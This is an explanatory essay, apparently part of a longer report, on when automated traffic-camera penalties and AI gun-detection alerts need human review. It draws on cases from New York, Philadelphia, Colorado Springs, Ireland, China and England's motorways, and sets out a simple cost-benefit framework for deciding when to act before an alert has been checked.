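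The city's transport department says a person reviews every violation. Its cameras of all types issue more than 40,000 violations a day. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 83 people working eight hours without a break. The department would not say how many reviewers it has or how they missed the errors. One driver, Johnatan Cuji, pointed out that the picture on his ticket showed his car in a legal space, which a reviewer could also have seen by looking for the edge of the bus lane.

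The programme also has a check that needs no reviewer. Two buses must photograph the same vehicle before the city issues a ticket, with a five-minute grace period in a bus lane, according to ABC7 New York's *MTA bus cameras doling out tickets for double parking outside Bronx school*. The second picture helps rule out a car that stopped only briefly, but it can't reveal that a parking space is missing from the map if both buses use the same faulty map.

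George Han received about a dozen of the tickets. Rose (2025) reports in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* that Han tried to fight them in court without much success, and that letters of apology arrived only after a local television station covered the story. The MTA then cancelled all the wrong tickets and refunded anyone who had paid. The fine for a first offence is low, but fines rise with repeat offences, so ten wrong tickets in a year would come to $2,000.

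Charley Territo of Hayden AI told Rose that the problem "had nothing to do with the AI" and was "a configuration issue". If he is right, a test of how well the software recognises parked cars would not have found it. An agency also has to test the map, the dates and the rules.

The MTA has good reason to keep the cameras. It says buses on routes with cameras are 5 per cent faster and have 20 per cent fewer collisions. The programme covered 62 routes by June 2026, according to the MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, June 12* (2026).

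### Faults outside the picture

Other camera programmes have failed in ways that a reviewer looking at a photograph would probably miss. In Philadelphia, a problem with road signs led to refunds of more than $1.2 million to over 12,000 drivers, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia Parking Authority refunds more than $1 million in speed camera violations*. In Colorado Springs, the police could have had the right car and speed and still charged the wrong amount, because a software update by the vendor in July 2026 doubled drivers' fines, as Sinton (2026) reports in *Colorado Springs police issue refunds after speed camera software error doubles fines*.

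Even measuring equipment can fail. Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reports that faults in two fixed cameras in Ireland invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences.

### China's Article 41

China requires human review of camera evidence. Under Article 41 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), an agency must review what its electronic monitoring equipment records. The agency can't use a record as evidence for a penalty if it hasn't reviewed the record or if the record fails the review. The revised law took effect on 15 July 2021, according to NPC Observer's *Administrative Punishments Law of the People's Republic of China*.

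Article 41 covers the cameras as well as the images they record. The agency must confirm through legal and technical reviews that its cameras meet the relevant standards, mark them clearly, and publish their locations. It must also promptly tell the person what the camera recorded and make it easy to reply. The article has no exception for small fines, so in this respect it is stricter than a system that lets a machine issue minor penalties on its own.

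The law sets no minimum time or method for the review, so a reviewer could presumably satisfy it with a glance. The reviewer must check whether the record is authentic, clear, complete and accurate, but a sharp photograph of a legally parked car might pass that test. Article 40 partly addresses this by forbidding a penalty when the facts are unclear or the evidence is insufficient. These rules don't show how carefully Chinese officials review camera records in practice.

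### Acting before anyone has checked

Suppose software reports a possible gun in a school, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check the footage. Staff can take a step immediately or wait for the answer. Let p be the chance that the alert is right, D the harm that two minutes of delay would allow if it is right, and F the harm the step would do if it is wrong. Acting before the review is better when:

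p × D > (1 − p) × F

The alternative here is to wait two minutes, so D includes only the harm that the delay would cause. In the earlier formula for arrests, the alternative was to let a guilty person go.

The table assumes that one alert in 100 is right, a higher rate than in Baltimore County's schools, where fewer than 1 per cent of alerts required the police. The harms are invented, and D is 1,000 in every row to keep the comparison simple.

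| Step | Harm if the alert is false (F) | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Act now if the alert is at least this likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the classroom doors | 1 | about 1 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Send police towards the school | 5 | about 5 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Point guns at the person and handcuff them | 500 | 495 | 10 | 33% |

A weak alert justifies locking the doors and sending the police, but not pointing guns at anyone. Locking a door protects people, and staff can unlock it two minutes later with little harm done. Pointing a gun at a teenager makes them fear being shot, which nobody can undo, and the gun may go off by mistake.

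These numbers depend heavily on how long the review takes. If a reviewer could answer in ten seconds instead of two minutes, and the harm from delay fell in proportion, D would be about 83. The expected harm from waiting would then be about 0.8, slightly less than the harm from locking the doors. So an agency that keeps a reviewer ready has much less need for an emergency exception.

Independent evidence can justify a stronger response. Suppose someone phones the police to report a gun at the same school, and such a call is 100 times as likely if there is a gun as if there isn't. The chance that the alert is right then rises from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is above the threshold for the last row. A call from a teacher who has only seen the alert would not raise the chance, because it isn't independent evidence.

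Police officers could reasonably object that they have to protect themselves, because a person with a real gun may shoot first. That risk is part of D, and in some cases it will be large. But officers can often reduce it by keeping their distance, taking cover and looking at the alert picture before they approach.

American law has no general exception that lets police search someone on an unverified anonymous tip about a gun. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers frisked him and found one. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that the search was unlawful because the police had no reason to think the caller was reliable. It left open whether a report of a bomb could justify a search on so little evidence, and noted that officials may need less to justify a protective search in a school or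 an airport. Officers have less excuse for not checking an AI alert than an anonymous call, because the alert comes with a picture.

Protective steps still need limits. An hour's lockdown with armed officers searching classrooms is far more frightening than two minutes behind a locked door. If false alarms happen every week, staff may stop locking the doors. Someone must also be responsible for ending the response, or a reversible step may stay in place longer than it should.

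### Conditions for light review

Both exceptions fit one comparison. Let e be the share of alerts that are wrong, c the share of those errors that a reviewer would catch, and k the cost of a review, including any harm from delay. F is again the harm of acting on a false alert. A review is worth making when:

e × c × F > k

If one in 2,000 notices from a speed camera on a road with a fixed limit is wrong, a wrong notice does $300 of harm, and a reviewer would catch half the errors, then reviewing a notice prevents about 7.5 cents of harm on average. A minute of a reviewer's time might cost 50 cents, so the agency would do better to spend the money on testing the cameras.

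The opposite is true of Queensland's phone and seat belt cameras. The vendor's staff dropped about 95 per cent of the flagged cases. If nearly all those rejections were right, and a wrong fine also does $300 of harm there, each review prevents about $285 of harm on average. Light review would be indefensible until the software became far more accurate. In an emergency, the balance changes because delay can make k very large.

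The formula has a flaw, which is that it also recommends skipping the review when reviewers can't see the errors (when c is close to zero). In that case the agency needs a different check. It also treats each alert separately, although one fault can affect thousands of people. Light review of a penalty is therefore defensible only if all of these conditions hold:

- Someone other than the vendor has tested the whole process in use, including maps, signs and dates, and found that errors are rare.
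- The recording proves the breach, without any guess about who someone is or what they intended.
- A wrong penalty does little harm, and the agency can fully undo it.
- The person receives the evidence promptly and can contest it at little cost.
- Someone looks for patterns of error and has the power to stop the system and correct every affected case.

When an alert is urgent, the agency may act before it has proof, but only with protective steps it can quickly reverse. A reviewer must keep checking the alert during the response and be able to call it off. An unreviewed alert alone does not justify pointing a weapon at someone or arresting them.

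Benefit cuts and visa terminations based only on data matching fail these conditions.

### A hard case on England's motorways

England's variable speed cameras seemed to meet most of the conditions. They measured speed with government-approved equipment, stored a record and enforced a numerical limit. But the limit on these roads changes with the traffic, so the cameras also needed correct data on the limit the signs were showing.

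Speed cameras did not always enforce the limit shown on the signs. According to Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding*, there was a delay of about ten seconds between the signs and the cameras. A driver could pass a sign showing 60 mph while the camera was still enforcing 40, and be wrongly accused of speeding even though the camera had measured their speed correctly.

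In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, the roads minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in December 2025 that the fault had caused about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of roughly 6 million on the affected cameras. Judged by error rate alone, the system was excellent, since only about one activation in 2,300 was wrong, and not all of those led to a penalty.

To catch the error, a reviewer would have needed a separate record of what the sign displayed at that second. Confirming the car, the plate and the speed would have added little. Drivers were also unlikely to notice the error, since few people remember exactly which temporary limit they passed several days earlier. The investigation that exposed the fault began with a challenge to a speeding offence on the M5 motorway, which supports the case for a right to contest, but by then the fault had been producing wrong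 activations for about four years.

National Highways, the government company that runs these roads, was also slow to act. It first learned of an issue in January 2025 but did not have the supplier stop sending the data to police until October. An independent review quoted in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) found that the company's senior leaders did not take ownership of the issue "as swiftly and decisively" as they should have. The review identified ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem. Ames is a persistent critic of the company, but the review's own words support this part of the criticism.

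Correcting the errors affected far more people than the errors did. Police chiefs told forces to cancel prosecutions in progress whether or not the fault had affected them. Tens of thousands of drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled, and many of them had presumably been speeding. The government promised to give refunds and remove wrongly imposed points, but a refund may not make up for the harm to someone who lost their licence and their job.

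The speed cameras had official approval throughout the years in which they wrongly flagged drivers as speeding. *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026) reports that the Home Office revoked this approval in November 2026, which made the cameras effectively unusable for catching speeding drivers. Ames reports that further testing found a possible second fault from the same 2019 upgrade.

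The case doesn't meet the conditions on testing the whole process and stopping it quickly. But it doesn't show that a person should have studied all 6 million activations, because a simple rule could have prevented many of the errors. Each camera could have ignored speeds for 30 seconds after the limit changed. On a road where the limit changed 20 times a day, this would have stopped enforcement for a total of ten minutes a day.
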